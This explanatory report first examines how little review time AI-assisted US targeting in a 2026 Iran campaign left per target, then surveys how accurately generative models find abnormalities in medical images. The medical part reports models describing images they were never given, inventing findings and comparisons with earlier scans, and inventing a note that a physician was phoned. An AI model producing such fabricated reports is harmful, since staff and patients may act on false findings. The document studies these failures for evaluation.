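The US military publishes the number of targets it strikes but not how long anyone spends checking them. General Dan Caine said at a Pentagon briefing on 2 March 2026 that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran (Department of War, transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). A single reviewer checking those targets one at a time over the 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each.

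In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) reports that army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. That would leave a single reviewer 3.6 seconds per decision. The goal includes decisions to dismiss a target, some of which may be easy.

No single person reviews all the targets. Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, the army unit that developed this use of Maven, needed about 20 people in exercises to match the performance of the US targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. The last column of the table shows how much of one person's time each target could get if 20 people were on duty around the clock and did nothing else. The number of people who reviewed targets in the Iran campaign is not public.

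| Pace | One reviewer | 20 reviewers in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days (Iran, 2026) | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 84 minutes |
| 1,000 targets in a day (Iran, first day) | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 targets in a day (claimed capacity of Maven) | 17 seconds | 5 minutes 46 seconds |
| 1,000 decisions in an hour (army goal) | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

The figures for the whole campaign and for 5,000 targets a day come from War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs. If an analyst, a munitions specialist, a lawyer and a commander all had to look at each target, they would have 18 seconds each out of the 72 in the last row. A cell of 2,000 people making decisions at the same rate would have two hours of staff time per decision. Working faster and cutting staff both reduce the time for checking, and Maven's supporters advertise the two together.

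Targets prepared in advance get more time than the table suggests. Caine said the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets, and he mentioned hundreds of "pre-planned" ones. War on the Rocks gives a different impression, reporting that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The later pace fits Caine's account better. Cooper put the total at nearly 2,000 targets after almost 100 hours, so the next three days added no more than the first day alone. That slowdown is consistent with the first strikes using up a prepared list, although the supply of aircraft and munitions also limits the pace.

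However, information about a target goes out of date. Someone has to check shortly before the strike that a building is still used as it was when planners put it on the list, and a high tempo leaves less time for this last check. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some Democrats in Congress have asked whether AI was partly to blame for the February strike that hit an Iranian elementary school.

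Some of the time that Maven saves was previously spent on copying data rather than checking it. Lyngaas quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, as saying that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. According to C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, an officer of the 18th Airborne Corps said that passing on a target now takes less than a minute. Less copying by hand also means fewer copying errors, and it could give analysts more time to look at each image, unless commanders use the saved time to have more targets checked.

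One account suggests that some staff do neither. In an interview reported in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. She describes an army targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea of why the machine had flagged each target. This is a single anecdote, and it does not show how many of the targets were wrong. It is compatible with Defense Secretary Hegseth's assurance to the Senate that "humans make decisions", since the targeter did decide. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

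### Patriot's friendly fire in 2003

The best-documented cases of automation under time pressure are the two in which the Patriot missile system shot down friendly aircraft. Official inquiries examined both. The system classified objects in the air by fixed rules.

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend. A Patriot battery's computer identified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic friend-or-foe query, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

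The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several failures. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

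The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not focus on recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A human approved this shot, but the approval added almost no protection against error because the crew had no independent view of the aircraft. US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

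The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 that the Patriot system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. Its pilot, Nathan White, was killed. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the investigation traced the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries and a command post, so involving more people than a single crew did not prevent it.

Years of relying on a system can also weaken the skills operators need when it is wrong. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

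Friendly fire also had causes other than automation. In a third incident described by the Defense Science Board, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby American carrier and narrowly missed another. The Navy's investigation, described in Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, found a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

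### When a check is worth the delay

The cost model for acting on an alarm can be extended to cover delay. As before, *p* is the probability that the target is real and C_FP the cost of acting on a false alarm. Suppose that a check catches a share *c* of false alarms, and that the delay it causes does harm *D* whenever the target is real. If the check never rejects a real target, it is worthwhile when:

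c × (1 − p) × C_FP > p × D

The launcher detector's alarms are real only 8% of the time. If a second look catches 80% of the false ones, striking immediately is better only when losing time on a real launcher does more than nine times as much harm as striking a harmless vehicle. Under a heavy missile attack, firing immediately is the better choice because almost every alarm is real and a late shot may let a missile hit a base.

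*D* also changes from second to second. While an interceptor can still reach the missile, a Patriot crew loses little by waiting, apart from the chance of a second shot. If the crew waits past that point, it can no longer intercept the missile. In the Tornado case, waiting would probably have given the crew new information, because the aircraft's path was about to change. Waiting is much less useful when the operator will only look at the same picture for longer.

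An alert that only moves a scan to the front of the queue avoids most of the trade-off between speed and accuracy, because a radiologist still reads the image. The trade-off returns if the hospital uses the time saved by AI-drafted reports to give radiologists so many extra scans that they can't check the drafts properly.

Commanders have a serious argument for speed. Lyngaas describes the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a term coined by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, and writes that the side that completes it faster has an advantage. An army that needs an hour to confirm a mobile launcher may find it gone, and the launcher's next missile could kill people. Patriot's record supports the argument for speed. The Defense Science Board judged eight of its nine engagements of Iraqi missiles in 2003 to be successes and the ninth a probable one, and none of the nine missiles caused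 damage or deaths among coalition forces. A rule that required headquarters to approve every shot might have saved the Tornado but let a missile through. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, goes further, claiming in *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026) that machines can sometimes outperform human operators.

The argument for speed is strongest for missiles in flight and launchers about to fire. It is weaker for a headquarters or a factory, which will usually still be there in an hour. Surprise can justify hitting many such targets at once, but planners know about them in advance and can check them before the first aircraft takes off. After the opening strikes, a faster pace against fixed targets mostly means more strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, as saying that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with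 military victory". O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region nearly nine months after the first 1,000 targets were hit.

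## How accurately do generative models find abnormalities in medical images?

In 2023, general vision-language models rarely named the correct diagnosis from an image alone. By 2026, the best models were nearly as accurate as radiologists on one collection of difficult cases. But experiments also show that models can answer many questions about medical images without receiving the image, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can find a lesion.

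### Seven models on 180 images

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 180 cases from a German university hospital, split equally between X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. For each case, two radiologists chose a single image that clearly showed the problem. The researchers asked each model for the most likely diagnosis twice, first with the image alone and then with the patient's age, sex and main complaint as well. An answer counted as correct if the first diagnosis in it matched the one that doctors had reached from the full scan, the clinical information and any follow-up.

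The models were right in 17.3% of the 2,520 readings. Gemini 2.0 did best with 29.2%, followed by ChatGPT-4o (23.3%), Claude Sonnet 3.7 (19.4%), Google Vision AI (15.8%), Perplexity (14.7%), LLaVA-Med (10.6%) and LLaVA (8.1%). Accuracy was 20.7% on CT, 17.3% on X-rays and 13.9% on MRI.

Clinical context more than doubled accuracy, from 10.6% to 24.0%. The effect was largest for LLaVA-Med, a model trained on biomedical images, which got 4 of the 180 cases right from the image alone and 34 with context. Context helps radiologists too, because it tells them where to look. But the models' explanations often cited the patient's symptoms and nothing specific in the image, so at least part of the gain probably came from guessing a likely disease from the symptoms.

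Context also turned some right answers wrong, which the net gain of 168 correct diagnoses doesn't show. At most 134 answers changed this way, because the models gave only 134 correct answers without context.

In *Revolution or risk?*, Huppertz and colleagues, members of the same group, had found a similar pattern with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. Its first diagnosis was correct for 8.3% of 206 images without context and 29.1% with it. Von der Stück and colleagues ran their tests between December 2024 and March 2025, so their results are also too old to describe current models.

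### Difficult cases and newer models

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) compared five newer models with four radiologists and four trainees on 50 images (24 CT, 13 MRI and 13 X-ray). Doctors at several institutions submitted the cases, and two radiologists picked complex ones that had one clear diagnosis. An exact answer earned one point, and a partly correct answer earned half a point. Radiologists scored 83% and trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (29%), o3 (23%), Grok-4 (12%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (1%).

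Two months later, the team tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same 50 cases. The model scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs with more reasoning (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, 2025).

Gemini 3.0 Pro's lead over trainees is less certain than the title implies. With only 50 cases, its score of 51% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37 to 65%. The original paper gives the trainees' scores as 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which cannot average to their overall score of 45%. Weighted by the number of cases, they average about 56%, which would put the model level with the trainees. The improvement on GPT-5's 30% does not depend on the trainees' score and is harder to explain by chance.

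The team has since built a larger test, RadLE 2.0, with 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes its results for 16 models. Each model must rate its confidence in every answer and may reply "I don't know". Confident answers earn the most points if correct and lose the same number if wrong. Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses of any model, nearly as many as the radiologists.

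On difficult single cases, the gap in plain accuracy shrank from 53 percentage points to a small one in about a year, although the two versions of the test use different cases. The lab has announced a full paper on RadLE 2.0, but until it appears, outsiders can't check how the team chose the cases or how much the results vary between runs.

### General and specialised models

A model trained specifically on medical images may be a better choice for a hospital than a general model. The table compares the two kinds on the same test sets. The mammography results come from *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), and the chest X-ray results come from *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026). The hallucination rates come from a study with Stanford radiologists that the company Harrison.ai cites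 in its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

| Test | General model | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| EMBED mammograms: cancer or not, accuracy | GPT-5: 52.8% | Mammo-CLIP: 82.3% |
| InBreast mammograms: grade of suspicion, accuracy | GPT-5: 36.9% | Network built for mammograms: 90.6% |
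| 1,852 yes-or-no questions on chest X-rays, balanced accuracy | Qwen3-VL-32B: 62.3% | Classifiers built on RAD-DINO: 68.5% |
| Stanford reader study: hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 2.5: 10.8% | Harrison.Rad: 5.7%; MAIRA-2: 19.3%; MedRAX: 53.8% |

Specialised models outperform generative models by the widest margin on mammography, with a gap of more than 50 percentage points on the InBreast dataset. The figures for the specialised models come from other papers, which may have used different subsets of the images or scored them differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

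RAD-DINO is a foundation model that converts a chest X-ray into numerical features. Lotfinia and colleagues added a simple classifier for each finding. The resulting system detects only those findings and can't generate text, but it had the highest balanced accuracy of all the systems they tested on these questions, by a modest margin.

Text-generating models trained on medical data can be less accurate than general ones. On the full set of 2,548 questions that Lotfinia and colleagues used, the general model Gemma-4-26B scored 68.8%, while the medical models MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B scored 58.2% and 47.9%. LLaVA-Med-7B did worse than answering "no" every time, which would have scored 52.0%. Size may explain part of the gap, since the medical models had 4 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma had 26 billion. In brain imaging, *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026) found that medically trained models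 were good at extracting technical details of a scan but diagnosed worse than general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The medical models in RadLE 2.0 also scored lower than the leading general ones.

The hallucination rates in the table can be compared only with each other. *HalluCXR* (2026) searched for hallucinations in chest X-ray reports using automatic keyword matching and found them in 71.2% of Gemini 3 Flash's outputs.

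Draft reports are more usefully compared with radiologists' reports. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* cites an evaluation by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology in which 113 participants judged reports on 117 cases. They found 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's drafts clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of the radiologists' reports. Harrison.ai has an interest in citing favourable studies, but outside organisations ran this one, and its model scored lower than the radiologists. The judges also rejected about one in five of the radiologists' reports, which shows how strict or divided they were.

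These results suggest that specialised training helps most when the task is narrow and developers have plenty of labelled examples. A large general model usually does better than a small medical one at open-ended diagnosis across many diseases.

### Why examination scores overstate clinical skill

Von der Stück and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.0% and o3 75.0% on a radiology board examination with many images, slightly above the average human candidate (72.9%). On Radiology's Last Exam, essentially the same two models scored 29% and 23%, while radiologists scored 83%. Datta and colleagues chose hard cases for that test, so it probably understates how well models do on everyday scans. But examinations can also make models look better than they are.

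In an exam question, someone has already selected the case and usually the image. A radiologist at work has to find a small bleed in a scan with hundreds of slices, whereas an exam question shows the slice that contains it. Examiners also favour cases with a definite answer, so exams tend to leave out those on which experts differ. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) compared Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and three radiologists with the majority opinion of five other radiologists, using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1. Where all five agreed, the three radiologists scored up to 0.98. Where only three of the five agreed, the best score for any finding was 0.72.

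A generative model can sometimes reach the right diagnosis from the text that accompanies a scan, without relying on the image. For example, it can learn from textbooks that a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen, fever and a high white-cell count probably has appendicitis. *Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4o Compared to Radiology Residents* (Tanyeri, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and six trainee radiologists on 45 emergency cases. Each case included four to seven selected slices of an abdominal CT scan, along with symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results. GPT-4o diagnosed 82% of the cases correctly, while the trainees scored between 76 and 89%. The researchers then showed GPT-4o the same slices without the clinical data and asked what emergency findings it could identify. Three quarters of the findings it listed were not in the images.

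Models may also have been trained on public test images. VQA-RAD, a common radiology benchmark, takes its images from a free online database. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that merely naming the benchmark in the prompt significantly raised models' scores, which suggests that the models had learned its questions or patterns. *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that benchmark developers record when they released their data and check for such contamination. Datta and colleagues keep their cases private, and a reverse image search found no copies of them online.

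Many tests contain few or no normal images. In one block of 452 questions in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, the finding asked about was always present. A language model that received no images scored 91.8% on this block because it nearly always answered "yes". On another 1,400 questions, where the finding was absent slightly more often than present, the same model scored 46.4%. Most chest X-rays in a hospital are normal, so a test without normal images leaves out most of the cases where a model could raise a false alarm.

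### Answers without the image

Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, and asked four leading models the same questions. The models kept 70 to 80% of their usual scores on average, and a larger share on the medical benchmarks than on the others. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft Research study of six models and six medical benchmarks, had also found that leading models often guessed correctly without the images.

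Guessing explains some of the accuracy that models keep without the images. A coin toss gets half of yes-or-no questions right, so a model that scores 70% with the images would keep 71% of that score by guessing without them. But guessing alone doesn't explain the results on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level questions with five options each. GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without the images and 65.5% with them, while random guessing would give 20%. Some of the questions include a patient history, from which a doctor could also work out a likely answer.

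The researchers also trained a small language model on the questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without ever giving it an X-ray. On a held-out test set, it beat every leading vision-language model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since it had no images, it must have relied on patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers, which would be useless in a hospital.

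Asadi and colleagues also tried to clean the benchmarks by dropping every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of MedXpertQA-MM. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 41.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 77.8% to 52.3%. These figures are probably too low. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them will be right on about half the questions, so the procedure discards many sound questions by chance. It also keeps questions whose text suggests a wrong answer. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, GPT-5.1 dropped to 15.4% after the same procedure. Its questions have up to five options, and guessing among five would be expected to score 20%.

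Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that they never supplied, and on average the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent scans, skin photographs and heart tracings, it named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported a normal result or no image. If an image fails to upload in a hospital, a model could therefore write a plausible report without it.

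### Changing the image while keeping the question

Removing the image shows what a model can do without it, but not whether the model uses an image it is given. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this by swapping one patient's chest X-ray for another's. If the first patient has a collapsed lung and the second does not, a model that relies on the image should change its answer from "yes" to "no".

LLaVA-Med never changed a correct answer, because it answered "yes" to every question. Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate of the models that wrote text, changed 54% of its correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer and 22% when the correct answer stayed the same. The difference of about 31 percentage points reflects how much the finding itself affected its answers, and would be 100 for a perfect system.

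In the same study, two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%. All the systems were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the comparison does not cover the leading commercial ones.

*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) tested nine leading commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 507 cases from colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, CT and brain MRI. Software erased the lesion from each image and filled the gap with plausible tissue. In a control version, it made an edit of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. The models answered questions about the images, such as "Is there a polyp?"

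The commercial models found 83 to 89% of the real lesions, but they also reported 41 to 62% of the lesions that software had erased from the images. To separate the effect of the lesion from that of editing, Gurram calculated how often a model denied the finding or referred the case after the lesion was erased, minus how often it did so after the control edit. A model whose answers don't depend on the lesion scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The commercial models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. MedScope-4B, a small model that Gurram trained on images edited this way, scored 0.76.

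However, some of the erased images may still have shown disease. Two trainee physicians, who didn't know which images had been edited, still reported the finding in 55% of their readings of erased images. Colonoscopy was the only type of imaging where their readings suggested that the erasures had worked. On those images, the commercial models still reported 45% of the erased polyps, and MedScope-4B reported 1%.

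If a model finds about 85% of polyps but also reports a polyp in 45% of images without one, its "yes" less than doubles the odds that a polyp is there. The false alarm rate may be lower on ordinary images without polyps than on edited ones. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and nobody has yet repeated it. But like the swap experiment, it shows that naming a finding in the question pushes some models towards an answer, and it extends that result to the leading models of late 2026.

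### What researchers have measured and what they have not

Researchers know most about how accurately generative models detect common findings on single chest X-rays, because large public collections of these images exist, but most studies use selected archived images. The Northwestern drafting study comes closer to a validated error rate because it screened examinations from routine care, but its figures are for one purpose-built model and do not apply to a commercial chatbot.

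Accuracy is harder to measure for rare findings. According to Lin and colleagues, rare diseases make up so little of most benchmarks that a model can score well overall and still consistently fail on them. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, F1 scores stayed below 0.35 for findings present in fewer than 1% of the samples, even where all five radiologists agreed on the label. Low prevalence alone reduces F1 by lowering positive predictive value, so these scores don't prove that the model was worse at recognising rare findings.

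A lack of training examples can affect accuracy more directly. MedScope-4B had a high average score on its main test, but when Gurram tried it on chest X-rays from another source, it found none of 48 collapsed lungs. He traced the failure mainly to the first stage of training, which had included only four images of the condition. After he retrained the model with more of these images, it found 53 of 100 collapsed lungs in new patients.

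Generative models are largely untested on three-dimensional scans in the form radiologists read. Von der Stück et al. and Datta et al. both reduced each CT or MRI scan to one image. *ABRA* (2026) comes closer to real work by having models operate the software radiologists use to view scans, including CT scans with lung nodules. When given the correct findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 marked lesions almost perfectly, scoring 1.00 and 0.98. When they had to find the lesions themselves, their scores fell to 0.02 and 0.03, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.25. The models could operate the software but were poor at searching for lesions, which single-image tests don't require.

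Comparison with earlier scans has received even less attention. A lung nodule that has doubled in size in a year is much more worrying than one that has looked the same for a decade, and radiologists routinely check for such changes. Lin and colleagues criticise current benchmarks for relying mostly on static images and call for series of scans from the same patient. *ABRA* includes some follow-up tasks with several lesions, in which models occasionally omitted lesions. Harrison.Rad 1.5 can use earlier images when drafting a report, but a general rating of a report's acceptability, like the one its predecessor received, does not measure how often a model detects that a nodule has grown.

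## Which errors in reading medical images matter most?

Many accuracy scores count all omissions equally. They penalize a draft report that leaves out a collapsed lung, which can be fatal, as much as one that leaves out harmless calcium in an elderly patient's aorta.

Some researchers now weight errors by harm. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) scores chest X-ray reports by giving each finding a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it changes treatment but can wait, 0.25 if it has little effect on care, and 0 if it is harmless. The weight depends on the patient, so calcium in the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may have a weight of 0.5 in a 25-year-old. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to normal findings. If a doctor orders a CT scan to look for a blood clot in the lungs and there is none, a draft report that doesn't say so contains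 a critical error, because it leaves the doctor's question unanswered.

Weighting by harm doesn't settle the ranking, however. Suppose an X-ray shows an urgent collapsed lung (weight 1) and a patch of pneumonia (0.5). CRIMSON adds up the credit for correct findings, subtracts the weight of invented ones and divides by the total weight of the real findings:

- A draft that leaves out the collapse scores 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33.
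- A draft that includes both findings and invents another urgent one scores (1.5 − 1) / 1.5 = 0.33.
- A draft that puts the collapse on the wrong side keeps two thirds of the credit for it and scores 0.78.

This scoring method penalizes naming the wrong side of the body only lightly, although a doctor who relied on the draft could put a drain into the healthy side of the chest. It penalizes missed and invented findings equally, although a radiologist can check an invented finding by looking at the spot the draft names.

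The table ranks errors in drafts that a radiologist will review. The order reflects harm, frequency and how hard each error is to notice, and is based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Rank | Error | Harm if nobody notices | Frequency | What a reviewer must do to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed urgent finding | Death or lasting injury | High for rare findings | Search the whole image |
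| 2 | Wrong side, place or size | Procedure on the wrong side, wrong follow-up | Lower | Compare every detail with the image |
| 3 | False statement of change | Growing cancer described as stable | High in some models | Open the earlier scan |
| 4 | Wrong certainty or advice | Delay or needless treatment | High, but often minor | Weigh the wording against the evidence |
| 5 | Invented finding | Needless tests, sometimes a needless procedure | Highest in most models | Look where the draft points |

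If nobody reviewed the drafts, invented findings would move up to second place, because a doctor might treat a collapsed lung that does not exist. The order also depends on the task. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* describes a planned scoring method with adjustable weights. It would give more weight to urgent findings in an emergency department, and to precise description and comparison in cancer follow-up.

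### Missed urgent findings

*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared reports by five models and by hospital radiologists on the chest X-rays of 478 emergency patients who also had a CT scan that day. Three chest radiologists rated the reports without knowing the source of each. They found an unacceptable and clinically important miss in 13.9% of their ratings of the radiologists' reports, compared with 5.3% for AIRead, a commercial model, and 16.8 to 43.0% for four open-source models.

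Nine of the patients had a collapsed lung on CT. AIRead and the radiologists each found seven, and the other models found five, four, two and none. With only nine cases, even the model that found none could have a true sensitivity of up to 34%. AIRead's lead over the radiologists also needs confirmation elsewhere. At least one of the study's authors is affiliated with AIRead's maker, and a doctors' strike increased the radiologists' workload for part of the study period.

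A larger study, summarised in the review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, found a smaller gap between AI drafts and radiologists' reports. Reviewers noted missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of the drafts and 17.8% of their ratings of the radiologists' reports. Models have improved in this respect. An earlier model made 0.29 clinically significant errors per report, compared with 0.10 in the original reports, according to an evaluation cited in *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*.

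A model's average accuracy can still hide a complete failure on one disease. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked small open models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Of the 432 X-rays with a collapsed lung, MedGemma identified 38% and Lingshu 67%. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" for all 432, although HuatuoGPT-Vision found 64% of the cases of infiltration, another abnormality. Both models failed again on 432 collapses that radiologists had outlined by hand, including the 144 largest. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times the size found 4%. These results do not extend to leading commercial models, but they show why a hospital needs an error rate for each urgent finding.

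### Why a fluent "normal" report is dangerous

The two failing models' answers expressed no doubt. HuatuoGPT-Vision often described the lungs as "well-expanded", and Qwen2.5-VL described what a collapse would look like before ruling it out. Qwen2.5-VL gave its answers an average probability of 97.6% but was right half the time.

Clear writing is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In the study by Lim and colleagues, raters judged the language clear in 88.0% of their ratings of Lingshu's reports and 78.1% of their ratings of the radiologists' reports, yet Lingshu had the most serious misses.

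Radiologists can check an AI-drafted report for false findings more easily than for missed ones. If the draft reports a collapsed lung that isn't there, the radiologist has a specific claim to check. But if it wrongly says "the lungs are clear," the radiologist has to search the image as if there were no draft to find the error, which uses up the time the draft was meant to save. A false alarm also tends to lead to a second look, while a patient whose image is wrongly reported as normal may be sent home.

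Most "normal" statements are true, which makes the false ones harder to catch. Suppose that 1% of X-rays show a collapse, and that the drafts miss half of these and never report one that isn't there. Of 10,000 drafts, 9,950 would report no collapse, and 50 of those would be wrong. A radiologist would see about one false all-clear in every 200, worded the same as the true ones.

### Invented findings

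*HalluCXR* counted 44,888 errors in 15,408 outputs from six models. Invented findings made up 50% of them and omissions 30%. Errors on normal X-rays were the most likely to count as severe, at 52%. That figure may be lower for ordinary reports, because a third of the prompts asked for possible diagnoses, which invites speculation about healthy patients.

Many errors in a report do little harm. Corbière and colleagues had a language model insert errors into CT reports and asked radiologists to mark every error they found. They marked 1,582 errors, mostly invented findings and errors of certainty, and rated 29% of the total as clinically significant. The inserted errors affect these proportions, so the proportions don't describe the errors models make by themselves.

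Corbière and colleagues also counted significant errors in reports by 13 CT models and compared them with a template that describes every patient as normal. Most of the models did worse than the template, because they invented more findings than they correctly reported. That is a very poor result for the models, but it also shows a weakness in counting errors. Because an invented finding and a missed one each count as one error, a template that would miss every tumour can still score better than a model.

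Published hallucination rates range from 0.3% to over 80%, partly because researchers count different things. *HalluCXR* counted omissions as well as false statements and found errors in 62 to 82% of each model's outputs. Lim and colleagues counted only statements that nobody could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as measurements or patient history. These appeared in 0.3% of the ratings for AIRead and 5.4 to 17.4% for the other models. MedVersa's draft report for a 26-year-old man with a large collapsed lung included an invented statement about communication with a physician. Such a statement could do more harm than an invented shadow on the lung if it convinced staff that somebody had already phoned the ward.

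### Wrong side, place or size

A draft report can name the right disease but put it in the wrong place. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* warns that reporting a collapsed lung on the wrong side can lead to a procedure on the healthy side. One probable cause of such errors is that "left" and "right" fit equally well into almost any sentence about the lungs, so the model can't easily choose between them from the wording. X-rays also show the patient's right side on the viewer's left, which may add to the confusion.

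Location errors made up 2.9% of all errors in *HalluCXR*, and severity errors, such as "mild" for "severe", made up another 4.2%. Both figures are too low because the researchers did not count these errors for GPT-5.1. One model, InternVL2, produced 44.5% of the location errors.

Baharoon and colleagues count placing a finding in the wrong lung as a significant error but ignore small differences in position within the same lobe. They count a measurement error as significant if it exceeds 2 mm for a lung nodule under 6 mm, or 4 mm for a larger nodule. A precise measurement can look reliable even if the model had no way to measure the nodule.

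### False change, wrong certainty and wrong advice

Radiologists usually write reports with the patient's earlier scans at hand, so the reports used for training often contain phrases such as "unchanged since the previous examination". A model can learn to write these phrases even if it receives only one image. Lim and colleagues gave their models no earlier scans, yet drafts by Lingshu and MAIRA-2 contained comparisons with earlier scans. If such a draft describes a growing nodule as stable, the patient may not get a biopsy until the cancer has spread.

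GREEN, an earlier scoring method whose instructions appear in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), has separate categories for inventing a comparison with an earlier scan and omitting a real change. *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* (Salehi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which training on preferred answers reduced the first error, cutting false mentions of earlier examinations 4.8-fold. A model that never mentions earlier scans would also avoid that error, so developers have to measure omitted changes as well.

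A correct finding can still mislead if the draft gets its certainty or meaning wrong. MedGemma detected the large collapse in the 26-year-old but described the squashed lung beside it as a possible tumour, infection or fluid. Salehi and colleagues give the example of a report that describes a new problem as an old one. Training on human feedback can also penalise uncertainty and so encourage confident answers, according to theoretical work they cite. In *HalluCXR*, incorrect clinical inferences made up 6.5% of errors.

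A report can describe an image correctly and still harm the patient by giving the wrong advice. "Small collapsed lung, repeat X-ray in six weeks" might suit a patient who has recovered, but it is dangerous for one who is about to go on a ventilator, which can force more air into the chest.

### How language habits produce errors

A vision-language model picks probable words, so the less evidence an image provides, the more the draft depends on what reports usually say. Suppose one training report in 100 reports a collapsed lung. The odds then start at 1 to 99, and the image evidence would have to multiply them by 99 to make "collapsed lung" as likely as "no collapsed lung". A real model doesn't calculate these steps separately, but the example shows why faint and rare findings are most likely to be missed. In the X-rays where radiologists had outlined the collapse, it covered a median of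 0.8% of the image.

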